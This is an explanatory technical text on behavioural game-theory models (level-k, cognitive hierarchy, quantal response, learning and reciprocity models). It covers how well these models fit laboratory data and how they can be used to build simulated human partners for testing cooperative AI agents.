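In a level-k model, a level-0 player does not think about the other players, and modellers often assume that it chooses at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level-0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level-1, and so on. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, developed and tested a theory of this kind for two-player games in which each player has three options. They proposed five types of player, who differ in what they expect of others and in how well they identify the best choice given those expectations.

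The best-known evidence comes from a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because any higher common guess gives each player a reason to go lower. If level-0 players average 50, the model predicts

guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which gives 33 at level 1, 22 at level 2 and 15 at level 3.

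Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of 20 German marks, then about $13. Nobody picked 0 in the first round. The average guess was 36.7, so the target was about 24. A player who reasoned to the equilibrium would have lost to one who stopped at level 2. Almost half of the guesses were near the level-1 and level-2 numbers, and at most 10 per cent were at level 3 or beyond.

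A guess of 22 could also be a hunch, so Nagel checked whether guesses clustered around the predicted numbers more than chance would explain, and found that they did. When she changed the multiplier from two thirds to one half, the average guess fell to 27, and with four thirds it rose to 60. The same model predicts both shifts, since its level-1 guess is 25 with one half and 67 with four thirds.

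In the stag hunt, a level-1 player expects the partner to choose at random. Stag is then worth 5 on average, less than hare, so the player picks hare. A level-2 player expects the partner to pick hare and does the same, as do players at every higher level. Players can all pick hare without disliking cooperation, because the level-1 player doubts that the partner will pick stag and higher-level players doubt it more.

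### The Poisson cognitive hierarchy

It is odd to assume that everyone else thinks exactly one step less than you do, and it becomes odder at higher levels. A level-5 player would have to believe that the world consists entirely of level-4 players, who are rare. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assumed instead that each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

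f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below, but overlooks anyone who thinks as much or more. The player's belief about the share of level-h players is therefore

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)], for h below k

With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40 per cent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1.

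The Poisson form assumes that each further step of reasoning takes more working memory, so fewer people should take it. If the ratio of level-k players to level-(k − 1) players is proportional to 1/k, the distribution is exactly Poisson. It has only one parameter to estimate, τ. Across 24 data sets from guessing games, the mean estimate of τ was 1.61 and the median 1.30. Sixty estimates from other kinds of game had a median of 1.55, and the middle half lay between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues therefore suggested 1.5 as a default for new games. But the estimates vary with the players and the game. In guessing games, τ was 1.0 for a group of chief executives and 3.7 for game theorists.

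The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models make different predictions when players benefit from choosing different actions. Suppose many firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market, and entry is profitable only if the number of entrants does not exceed demand. A level-1 firm expects half of the others to enter, so it enters when there is room for more than half. In a level-k model, a level-2 firm expects all the others to be level 1, so it stays out of large markets, which it expects to be overcrowded, and enters small ones, which it expects to be empty. A level-3 firm does the opposite. In experiments, entry rises smoothly with demand. The cognitive hierarchy model comes closer to this pattern because its level-2 firms expect a mixture of level-1 firms and firms that choose at random, and enter when they expect that mixture to leave room.

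Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, point out that a self-driving car built for drivers at one level of reasoning can behave poorly when it meets a driver at another. Their controller starts with a probability for each level and updates these probabilities as it watches the other car. The same mismatch can arise in cooperative tasks where partners have to split up the work without talking.

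### Noisy choice and quantal response

So far, every player above level 0 has chosen the best option without fail, however small its advantage. A level-1 player in the stag hunt would choose hare with certainty if it paid 7, and with equal certainty if it paid 5.01. People are not so precise. Psychologists noticed long ago that when people judge which of two lights is brighter, they are more often wrong when the difference is small. Economists use the same idea for choices between payoffs. In the *logit* form, the probability of choosing stag is

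P(stag) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ · (value of stag − value of hare)))

where λ is the *precision*. At λ = 0 the player tosses a coin, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. A costly mistake is always less likely than a cheap one. The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs, so a λ estimated in dollars means something different in soups.

Noise can be added to level-k, but McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, combined it with equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players choose noisily, they know that the others do too, and their beliefs about the others are correct. For the stag hunt with λ = 0.5, this means finding a p that reproduces itself:

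p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 · (10p − 7)))

The only solution is p = 0.035, so almost everyone chooses hare. Even if everyone expected 90 per cent of people to choose stag, stag would be worth 9, but at this precision only 73 per cent would then choose it. If people expected 73 per cent, only 54 per cent would choose it, and the share would keep falling. An equilibrium in which most people choose stag exists only when λ is above about 1.1.

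At higher precision, the stag hunt therefore has more than one quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit version still selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game as the noise goes to zero. In the stag hunt, the solution starts at p = 0.5, when choice is purely random, and falls steadily toward 0 as λ rises, which selects hare.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, objected that the general theory can fit any behaviour in any such game. Suppose one option pays 1 and another pays 2. The theory allows noise that adds 2 points to the worse option nine times out of ten and subtracts 18 the tenth time. This noise averages zero, yet the player picks the worse option 90 per cent of the time.

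Goeree and colleagues replied that researchers do not use the theory in this form. They assume that the noise is independent and identically distributed across options, so a worse option can never be chosen more often than a better one. In the stag hunt, this rules out any stag rate between 50 and 70 per cent, provided that players care only about their own points. If 60 per cent of people chose stag, for example, it would be worth 6, which is less than hare, so fewer than half of them should have chosen it. The objection still matters for test partners, because a modeller who adjusts the noise separately for each option can produce almost any partner and still call it human-like.

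A model can combine shallow reasoning with noisy choice. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) describes one in which players choose noisily and also underestimate how carefully others respond to payoffs. The cognitive hierarchy is a special case of this model. The paper's experiments provided significant evidence that noise depends on payoffs and, in some games, that players underestimate others' reasoning.

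### A noisy population in the stag hunt

Defining a small population of players for the stag hunt requires a rule for level 0, a precision λ, and a weight for each level. In this example, level-0 players choose at random, λ is 0.5, and the highest level is 2.

- Level 0 chooses stag half of the time.
- Level 1 expects this, so stag is worth 5 and hare 7. The logit formula gives hare a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73.
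- Level 2 expects level 1, who chooses stag with probability 0.27. Stag is now worth only 2.7, and the probability of hare rises to 0.90.

A Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5 puts 22, 33 and 25 per cent of players at these levels. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.28, 0.41 and 0.31. The share of the population that chooses stag is then

0.28 × 0.50 + 0.41 × 0.27 + 0.31 × 0.10 = 0.28

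The agent that earned 10 in self-play by always choosing stag earns about 2.8 with these partners. The best response is to choose hare, which earns 7, so the best-response gap is about 4.2 points.

These parameters are illustrative and were not fitted to this game. The example also mixes the two models by giving level-k players Poisson weights. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

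| Partners | Share choosing stag | Score of an agent that always chooses stag |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own copies | 100% | 10 |
| The population above | 28% | 2.8 |
| Same, but level 2 expects a mixture of levels 0 and 1 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with all levels and no choice noise | 11% | 1.1 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.35 |
| The population above, but level 0 chooses stag 80% of the time | 60% | 6.0 |

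Hare is the best response to all of the simulated human populations, so a test with any of them would flag the agent's policy as a failure. The size of the failure varies widely, with a gap of 1 point for the optimistic level 0 and more than 6 points for the quantal response equilibrium. The assumption about how level-0 players behave matters most here, even though these players do no strategic thinking, and it is harder to choose in a task with hundreds of moves.

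### What stag-hunt experiments support

Experiments support the direction of this prediction. Game theorists call an option *risk-dominant* in a game like this if it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to choose either option, and here that option is hare. Camerer and colleagues report that people in a wide range of experiments tended to choose the risk-dominant option over the one that would give everybody a higher payoff. Their model predicts the same behavior because level-1 players expect their partner to be equally likely to choose either option, and higher-level players make the same choice as level-1 players.

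The model also predicts an effect of group size. Suppose hare yields 4, while stag yields 10 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise. With one partner who chooses at random, stag yields 5 on average, so a level-1 player chooses stag. With two such partners, both choose stag only a quarter of the time, so stag yields 2.5 on average and the player chooses hare. Larger groups do end up with the worse outcome more often in experiments.

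This evidence is too coarse to confirm the figure of 28 per cent. A tendency towards hare is equally compatible with a stag rate of 11 or 3.5 per cent, and a tendency across many games may not hold in every one. A developer needs to know whether more than 70 per cent of first-time players would choose stag at these payoffs. If they would, the agent's policy would be right and the model's warning would be a false alarm.

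### Motives beyond one's own payoff

Shallow reasoning and noise cannot explain some ordinary cooperation. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which one player can give up 1 point so that another player gets 3. A player who cares only about their own points should keep the point whatever the other player is like, so the level of reasoning makes no difference. With a precision of 0.5, such a player would give by mistake 38 per cent of the time. But that rate would be the same if the gift were worth 300 points to the other player, and no amount of noise could raise it above one half. If people give more when a gift does more good, they must care about the other player's payoff in some way.

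The simplest way to model this is to add a share w of the partner's payoff to the player's own. A selfish player has w = 0, and a fully altruistic one has w = 1. In the stag hunt, the advantage of stag over hare becomes

10p · (1 + w) − 7

so a selfish player needs to be 70 per cent sure of the partner, while an altruist needs only 35 per cent. This changes the whole population. With altruists at every level above 0 and everything else as before, level 1 chooses stag with probability 0.82 and level 2 with probability 0.99. About 78 per cent of the population chooses stag, and the agent that always chooses it earns 7.8. That beats hare, so the policy that looked like a serious failure is now the best response, although the partners reason no more deeply than before and their precision is the same.

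A concern for fairness can instead reduce cooperation. Suppose a player loses half a point of satisfaction for each point they finish behind their partner, and a quarter of a point for each point they finish ahead. A lone stag-hunter finishes 7 points behind, so stag becomes less attractive, and a level-1 player chooses hare with probability 0.81 instead of 0.73. Adding social motives to a model therefore does not always increase cooperation.

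Risk aversion also makes people more cautious, though it concerns only the player's own reward. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, combine it with level-k and logit noise by replacing each payoff x with

U(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / α

where a larger α means more caution. With α = 0.1, the 10 points for stag count as 6.3 and the 7 points for hare as 5.0, and a player needs to be 80 per cent sure of the partner before stag is worth choosing.

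#### Reciprocity and reading intentions

A fixed w misses something that people do all the time, which is to help those who would help them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a model of this, the Bayesian Reciprocator, in which the weight on another player's payoff depends on what that player seems to be like:

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ · Bᵢⱼ

Here Rᵢ is player i's own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability i assigns to j also being a reciprocator. The sum is over all the other players. A reciprocator treats j as generously as an altruist would if it is certain that j is also a reciprocator, and as a selfish player would if it is certain that j is not.

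Players can't see each other's motives, so in the model they infer them from behaviour using Bayes' rule. Suppose Bob starts out believing that Alice is a reciprocator with probability 0.5, selfish with probability 0.25 and altruistic with probability 0.25, and that anyone does the opposite of what they intended 2.5 per cent of the time. Alice can give up 1 point to give Bob 3, but she keeps it. A reciprocator with the same starting beliefs about Bob would have given, since 3 × 0.5 is more than 1, and so would an altruist. Bob's belief that Alice is selfish therefore rises to 0.93, and his belief that she is a reciprocator falls to 0.05. On his turn, giving Alice 3 points is worth only 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 to him, so he keeps his point too.

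Now suppose Bob had kept his own point first. If Alice is a reciprocator, she has just concluded that Bob is probably selfish, so she should keep hers. When she does, Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator rises from 0.5 to 0.66. The same action leads to opposite conclusions because Bob considers what Alice believed about him. Otherwise, he could not tell a justified refusal from a selfish one, and two well-meaning players could end up punishing each other after a single accident.

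Reasoning about beliefs about beliefs can go on forever, and the number of nested models grows exponentially with depth. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this recursion by having the players track what they have all seen. Alice's estimate of what Bob believes is then what any observer would conclude from the events that both Alice and Bob saw.

The researchers tested the model in evolutionary simulations, in which successful types of player become more common. The reciprocator became the most common type once pairs played at least three games together. With nine games, it did better than selfish players as long as fewer than about 30 per cent of actions were mistakes. It also beat players who tried to keep payoffs equal. This shows that reciprocity based on inferred motives can survive among selfish players. No people played, so the simulations don't show whether people choose this way.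 There is separate evidence that Bayesian models of this kind match people's judgements about whether someone is helping or hindering another, but judging a stranger is different from deciding whether to give something up to benefit them.

A reciprocating partner could expose an agent's inability to cope when help is withdrawn, a fault that neither a selfish partner nor an altruistic one would reveal. An agent may have a good reason for a move that looks selfish, and an altruist will keep helping anyway. A reciprocator may stop, and the agent then has to win back its trust or do without its help.

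This matters less in the Overcooked kitchen, where the team has a single score. Caring about the partner's points only multiplies every payoff by 1 + w, which has the same effect on choice as a higher precision. Because everyone shares the points, no one can divide them fairly or unfairly. People may still resent doing most of the work, but a model can predict that only if it includes the cost of effort. The theory's inference method carries over most directly, applied to what a partner is trying to do next rather than to whether the partner deserves help.

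### Learning over repeated play

The models of shallow reasoning and noise were made to describe a first encounter with a game, but people play differently with practice. In Nagel's experiment, the same groups played four rounds and saw the results after each one. Guesses fell steadily, and when the multiplier was one half, more than half of them were below 1 by the fourth round. But the most common guess stayed around level 2 when measured from the previous round's average, so players were not simply reasoning more deeply. They also adjusted to their errors, correcting in the right direction about 73 per cent of the time when their last guess had been too high or too low relative to the target.

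Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, proposed a general model of such learning. Each option j has an *attraction* Aⱼ, a running score that determines how often the player chooses it, for example through the logit formula. After round t, the player updates it as follows:

N(t) = ρ · N(t − 1) + 1

Aⱼ(t) = [φ · N(t − 1) · Aⱼ(t − 1) + wⱼ · πⱼ(t)] / N(t)

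N measures past experience, and πⱼ(t) is the reward that option j produced, or would have produced, given what the other player did. The weight wⱼ is 1 for the option the player chose and δ for any other option. The parameter φ controls how fast old attractions fade, and ρ controls how fast old experience loses its weight. If δ = 0, people learn only from rewards they received, while if δ = 1, they learn just as much from rewards they missed.

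In the stag hunt, a level-1 player's attractions might start at the expected payoffs, 5 for stag and 7 for hare, with N = 1, φ = ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The player chooses hare, receives 7, and finds out that the agent chose stag, so choosing stag would have earned 10. The attraction of hare stays at 7 for any value of δ, but the attraction of stag depends on δ.

| Weight on missed rewards (δ) | New attraction of stag | Chance of choosing stag next |
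|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 0.58 |

Before the round, the chance of choosing stag was 0.27. An agent that keeps choosing stag will therefore move a partner with δ = 1 toward stag and one with δ = 0 toward hare. With δ = 0.5, the missed 10 points count as 5, which the partner already expected, so nothing changes. That partner learns only by trying stag, perhaps by mistake. After one success, the attraction of stag rises to 7.6, that of hare falls to 5.2, and the chance of choosing stag again is 0.78.

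Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. The estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, and those of φ were between 0.8 and 1. The data generally rejected both pure reinforcement, where δ is zero, and pure belief learning, where δ is one and ρ equals φ, although belief models did better in some games where one player's gain is another's loss. The estimates of ρ ranged from zero to φ, which makes it hard to choose a value for a new game. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong later replaced the key parameters with functions of the player's own experience, leaving one parameter to estimate. They tested this version on seven games and found that it predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original did.

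A partner with this kind of learning would begin its second game with an agent differently from its first, which the clones and the Hanabi proxies cannot do. But its attractions are tied to particular options, so they are of no use if the next game offers different ones, and it has no beliefs about the agent to use in their place. The Bayesian Reciprocator stores beliefs about the other player's motives, so it can apply them in a game that neither player has seen before.

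## How closely the models fit laboratory data

Economists often judged a model of limited reasoning by how well they could fit it to recorded choices, and usually compared it with at most one other model. That test favours flexible models. A developer who wants realistic partners needs to know how well a model predicts choices in games not used to fit it. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, tested five models this way, using ten published experiments with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They repeatedly set aside a tenth of the games, fitted each model to the rest, and calculated the probability it gave to the choices in the omitted games.

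In 82 per cent of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person took, so a single such action would have reduced the equilibrium model's score to zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore adjusted the equilibrium predictions by assuming that players choose at random some of the time. Even with this adjustment, equilibrium predicted worse than all five behavioural models in eight of the ten experiments.

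Models with only noisy choice did better than models with only limited steps of reasoning on about half of the data sets, and worse on the rest. Stahl and Wilson's model, now known as quantal level-k, combines the two and did best overall. This suggests that noise and shallow reasoning are separate features of human play, and that a simulated partner needs both.

The fitted parameters were less reassuring. Camerer and colleagues had suggested an average of 1.5 reasoning steps for the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, but the estimate from the pooled data was between 0.51 and 0.59. At an average of 0.55, 58 per cent of players would be at level 0 and choose at random. In the stag hunt described earlier, the predicted share choosing stag would rise from 11 to 29 per cent. A likely reason for the low estimate is that this model has no noise above level 0, so fitting it means counting a thoughtful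 player's mistake as a random level-0 choice. Quantal level-k also had implausible parameter values. Wright and Leyton-Brown got better predictions from a simpler model, the quantal cognitive hierarchy, in which noisy players respond to a mixture of all lower levels.

### Measuring completeness

On the pooled data, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model assigned people's choices, taken together, a probability about 10⁹⁰ times as high as random guessing did. This ratio is hard to interpret because even a modest advantage of 16 per cent per choice would compound to 10⁹⁰ over about 1,400 choices. It also doesn't show how much better another model could do.

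*Completeness* is easier to read. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, defines it as the share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline that a model achieves:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The baseline is usually random guessing. Nobody knows the lowest achievable error exactly, so researchers often use the error of a flexible machine-learning model instead. A score of 100 per cent then means that the model being tested predicts as well as the machine-learning model, whose error may still be higher than the lowest achievable.

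### Play in 2,416 games

Zhu and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They recruited 4,900 people online, and the 4,673 who finished each played 20 different games, making 93,460 choices in total. A computer generated the 2,416 games, which gave each player two options and payoffs between 1 and 50 points. Participants faced a new anonymous opponent every time and got no feedback until the end, so their choices show how people play a game they are seeing for the first time. The stakes were low, with $2 for taking part and up to 50 cents more from one randomly chosen game.

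The task for each model was to predict the share of people who chose each option. A guess of 50 per cent in every game had a mean squared error of 0.0875. A neural network that saw only the payoffs got this down to 0.0073. A level-1 model with logit noise and risk aversion, using the same parameters in every game, had an error of 0.0218. Its completeness was therefore

(0.0875 − 0.0218) / (0.0875 − 0.0073) = 0.82

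The researchers averaged this figure with the same calculation for R², another measure of accuracy, which also gives 0.82.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with noise | 77.5% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, adding separate beliefs about others' noise | 86% |
| Level 2, with a neural network setting both kinds of noise for each game | 96% |
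| Mixture of levels, with neural networks also setting the mixture | 97% |
| Neural network alone | 100% by definition |

In their 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues calculated the completeness of Nash equilibrium as 24 per cent from R² alone, which overstates how well the theory fits. Its mean squared error was 0.1625, nearly twice that of random guessing, which would make its completeness about −94 per cent. Equilibrium often predicts that everybody or nobody will choose an option, and squared error penalises these extreme predictions heavily when they are wrong.

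Risk aversion entered these models partly because of machine learning. As Liang recounts, Fudenberg and Liang looked at the games in which an algorithm predicted people's choices correctly and the level-1 model did not. In those games, people tended to avoid the risky option. With risk aversion added, the level-1 model predicted choices in their data as well as the algorithm did.

A score of 82 per cent still leaves the model's predicted share typically off by about 15 percentage points, the square root of its mean squared error of 0.0218. Some of this error is chance, because only about 39 people played each game. For a true share p and n players, chance contributes an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n, or roughly 0.004 across these games. Removing it leaves a typical error of about 13 points. In the stag hunt, where the threshold for choosing stag is 70 per cent, a developer can't determine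 the right policy from a prediction of 60 per cent with an error of that size.

The same calculation suggests that chance accounts for more than half of the neural network's remaining error. The network therefore approximates the best possible predictor fairly well, and the gap between 82 and 100 per cent mostly reflects regularities in people's behaviour that the simpler model misses.

### What changes from game to game

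Most of that gap closes when a model's parameters can vary between games. In the versions that reach 96 and 97 per cent, neural networks set the parameters from the payoffs, and the equations for noisy choice and levels of reasoning then produce a prediction. The most important parameter is the noise in people's own choices. A level-2 model in which only this noise varied reached 94 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for one in which only beliefs about other people's noise varied. In the fitted model, people's own precision averaged 9.28 and the precision they expected of others averaged 1.09, so people chose as if others were much more careless than they were themselves.

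Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of a game that predict how noisy choices will be, and combined them into a complexity index. Choices were more precise when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were noisier when payoffs varied more, when finding a stable choice took more steps of reasoning, and when the two options were hard to compare. The researchers measure difficulty of comparison by taking the average size of the payoff difference between the options across the other player's two choices, then subtracting the difference between the options' average payoffs. In the stag hunt, stag pays 3 more than hare if the other player chooses stag and 7 less if the other player chooses hare, an average difference of 5. The average payoffs are 5 for stag and 7 for hare, a difference of 2, so the score is 3. The score is zero when one option is better whatever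 the other player does.

The researchers tested the index in a preregistered experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, who rated their certainty after each choice. In games with a higher index, people took longer (a correlation of 0.23) and felt less certain (0.24), and their choices depended less on which option was worth more. These correlations are small, but nobody had fitted the index to response times or ratings, so they are independent evidence that it measures difficulty. A developer can calculate the index from the payoffs alone and make simulated partners noisier in harder games. But the index accounts for only a third of the variation in the noise that the neural network estimated, and calculating it requires a table of payoffs, which a kitchen game doesn't have.

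A high completeness score may also reflect flexibility. Liang recommends checking how well a model fits randomly generated data, since a good fit to human data means little if the model can fit anything. The level-1 model is not very flexible, because its few parameters stay the same across all 2,416 games. A model that sets the noise separately for each game is much more flexible, because changing the noise lets it produce any share from 50 to 100 per cent for the option it rates as better. The networks had to predict the noise in games they had not seen, so they must have found a real pattern, but the pattern may not be carelessness. The feature with the largest weight in the complexity index is how far a player's highest possible payoff exceeds the other player's. People who stand to gain more may sometimes choose the option that is better for the other player. These models do not include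 social motives, so such generosity would be counted as noise. A partner built from them would make random mistakes where a real person might be reliably generous.

### What a fitted level means

The tests also provide little information about how many steps ahead people think. In the preprint by Zhu and colleagues, models with risk aversion and separate beliefs about others' noise scored 86 per cent at level 2 and 86.5 per cent at level 3. Quantal response equilibrium, which has no levels, scored 86 per cent with the same additions.

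Part of the problem is deciding how level-0 players behave. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, point out that a quantal cognitive hierarchy requires an assumption about this. Level-0 players might follow a simple rule instead of choosing at random, without predicting what their partner will do. In the stag hunt, a player who seeks the highest possible payoff, or the highest total for both players, chooses stag, while a player who wants the best worst case chooses hare.

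GameNet, which Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown introduced in 2016, uses a neural network to learn from data how level-0 players behave. Further layers model players who respond to them. GameNet predicted much better than a model with random level-0 players, but it did best when its designers treated everyone as level 0. Taken at face value, this would mean that people don't reason about each other at all.

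d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, showed that the result has another explanation. They proved that GameNet's level-0 network can itself reason strategically, by writing down weights that make it do so. With these weights, the network finds the option that could give the other player the highest payoff, looks up its own payoffs if the other player takes that option, and makes a noisy choice between them. In the stag hunt, the other player's highest payoff comes from stag, and stag is also the better reply to it, so the network usually chooses stag. This is a prediction followed by a response to it, which a level-0 player is not supposed to make.

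The researchers then built ElementaryNet, a network that can't do this. For each outcome of the game, it combines the two players' payoffs into one number, such as their sum, and passes only that number to the rest of the network. A network needs the other player's payoffs to predict that player, and its own payoffs to respond well. With only the sum, it can't distinguish an outcome that pays 10 and 0 from one that pays 0 and 10. d'Eon and colleagues proved that this restriction rules out strategic reasoning in a precise sense, even if the network combines several such calculations.

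The comparison covered 26,553 choices in 366 games from twelve experiments. Without higher-level players, ElementaryNet predicted worse than the simple model with random level-0 players. With them, it predicted as well as the best version of GameNet. People's choices therefore reflect some response to what others are likely to do, which supports the first premise.

The share of people who respond in this way is much less certain. The model with random level-0 players put 33 per cent of people at level 0, while the models with ElementaryNet put over 70 per cent there. Changing the maximum number of levels made relatively little difference to accuracy. A fitted level is therefore best read as part of a formula that predicts choices, not as a measurement of how many steps of reasoning a person took.

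Two populations of simulated partners could match the same laboratory choices about equally well and still differ greatly in how many partners would respond to a teammate's signals. For example, if an agent heads for the plates to show that it will serve the soup, a partner that forms beliefs about its teammate can respond by fetching more onions, but a level-0 partner with a fixed rule will carry on as before.

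### Repeated play

The results above concern a person's first choice in a new game. Repeated play is harder to predict because people react to what has happened. Liang describes a study of one repeated game in which experience-weighted attraction, Camerer and Ho's learning model, was only about 30 per cent complete. Players sorted the actions into two classes and switched between actions within a class more often than by chance. Once the researchers added recent use of each class to the model, it predicted as well as the best machine-learning method. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, economic models come close to machine learning at predicting the average rate of cooperation.

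In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) automated the search for missing patterns. They used existing data on 411 people who made 129,087 choices in games of rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents. Seven followed a simple rule, such as playing whatever would have beaten the person's last move, 90 per cent of the time. The other eight looked for patterns in the person's play and tried to exploit them.

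The researchers gave the data to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program to improve its score, here based on how accurately the program predicted people's next moves and how simple it was. For comparison, they extended experience-weighted attraction. They added reasoning about the opponent and separate attractions for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds. The best discovered program predicted people's choices significantly better than this extended model and about as well as a recurrent neural network, a flexible network for sequences.

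A simpler program did almost as well. It learns the value of each move given what both players did in the previous round, and after each round it updates only the value of the move it made. It also predicts the opponent's next move from how often they have played rock, paper and scissors, and favours the move that would beat it. It tends to repeat its own last move as well. The program's behaviour resembles level-1 play with memory and a tendency to repeat itself, and is simple enough to use in a simulated partner.

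Two features of the test limit what it can show about partners. The programs predicted each move from the real history of the game, but a simulated partner has to continue from its own earlier moves, so its errors can build up as a clone's do. Wang and colleagues also fitted one set of parameters to everybody, because most participants had played only one game, and they note that the programs describe average behaviour.

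### Averages and individuals

A model can predict a population's average behaviour perfectly without matching any individual's behaviour. Suppose an agent and its partner each choose A or B for ten rounds and earn a point whenever they match. In one population of partners, everyone chooses A or B at random, each half of the time. In another, half of the people always choose A and the rest always choose B. A model that predicts A 50 per cent of the time matches the average of both populations, but a test comparing two agents would give very different results with each population.

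| Agent | Everyone chooses A half of the time | Half always choose A, half never do |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 5 points with every partner | 10 points with half, 0 with the others |
| Starts at random, then copies the partner's last choice | 5 points with every partner | 9.5 points on average with every partner |

With the random partners, no agent can average more than 5 points, so both agents have a best-response gap of zero and appear faultless. Testing with the second population shows that the first agent fails completely with half of its partners. Its average score is still 5, so a developer who looked only at averages would miss the failure again.

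Most of the evidence for the models doesn't distinguish a population in which each person keeps one level throughout from one in which each person picks a new level for every game. Zhu and colleagues fitted their models to the share of people choosing each option, and say they studied differences between games rather than between participants. Wright and Leyton-Brown scored individual choices but treated each one as a separate draw from the whole mixture of levels, so their score would be the same for both populations.

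This matters less when an agent meets each partner for only one round. The agent cannot find out which type of partner it has met in time to adjust, and its average score depends only on the share of partners who choose A, so the fitted averages are enough to predict average scores. But most tasks for a cooperative agent involve many decisions with the same partner, and developers want to test, among other things, the agent's ability to learn about that partner.

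Developers could also give each simulated partner a fixed level and noise setting for the whole game. This would make each partner consistent, and a search for failures might then only need to include every type, not get their proportions right. However, the developer would be assuming that real people are consistent too. If people actually change their approach from one moment to the next, an agent could fail with these partners in ways it never would with people. Behaviour cloning doesn't easily solve this problem, because clones can also average over people.

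The better remedy is to use data that link several choices to the same person. Asking each person in the example to choose twice would settle the matter, because random choosers would switch about half of the time and the others never would. Zhu and colleagues recorded 20 choices from each participant, so their data could support this kind of test across games. But 20 choices reveal little about one person. Even a simple rate, such as how often someone takes the safer option, would have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

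## How much human variation a modelled population covers

A population of simulated partners can reflect human variation by containing each type of person in the right proportion, or by containing every type in any proportion. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) call these aims density matching and support coverage, and argue that stress tests need support coverage. Rare users with extreme habits often cause the serious failures, yet a modeller who fits only the overall proportions loses very little accuracy by leaving them out.

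Developers need to know how common each type of partner is to predict an agent's average score. When looking for failures, they can have the agent play as many games with a rare type as with a common one, and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

### Oversampling rare types

Take the earlier example in which 98 per cent of partners have a best-response gap of 5 points and 2 per cent have a gap of 50. Suppose the developer can afford 200 games. If the games followed the real proportions, only 4 would involve the rare type, so the developer plays 100 with each. The plain average gap is then 27.5 points, far higher than users would experience. To correct it, the developer gives each game a weight:

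weight = type's share of users / type's share of test games

| Partner | Share of users | Test games | Weight of each game | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common type | 98% | 100 | 1.96 | 5 |
| Rare type | 2% | 100 | 0.04 | 50 |

(100 × 1.96 × 5 + 100 × 0.04 × 50) / 200 = 5.9

This is the correct average, and the developer now has a much more precise estimate for the rare type. If the gap varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the rare type's average is 10 points with 4 games and 2 points with 100. The estimate of the overall average becomes slightly less precise, with its standard error rising from about 1.4 to 2 points, because fewer games go to the common type.

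When almost every run succeeds, oversampling can also improve the overall estimate. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot that fails in 0.036 per cent of runs. Ordinary testing would need about 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce a hundred. The researchers instead sample risky scenarios more often and reweight the results, while giving every scenario some chance of being drawn.

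A developer can put off finding out how common each type of user is, but has to include every type in the test from the start. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how an estimate becomes unstable when a test draws too few of the cases that matter, because their weights become too large. If a type makes up 2 per cent of users but only 0.1 per cent of test games, each of its games counts as 20. If the type is absent from the test, no weighting can correct for that.

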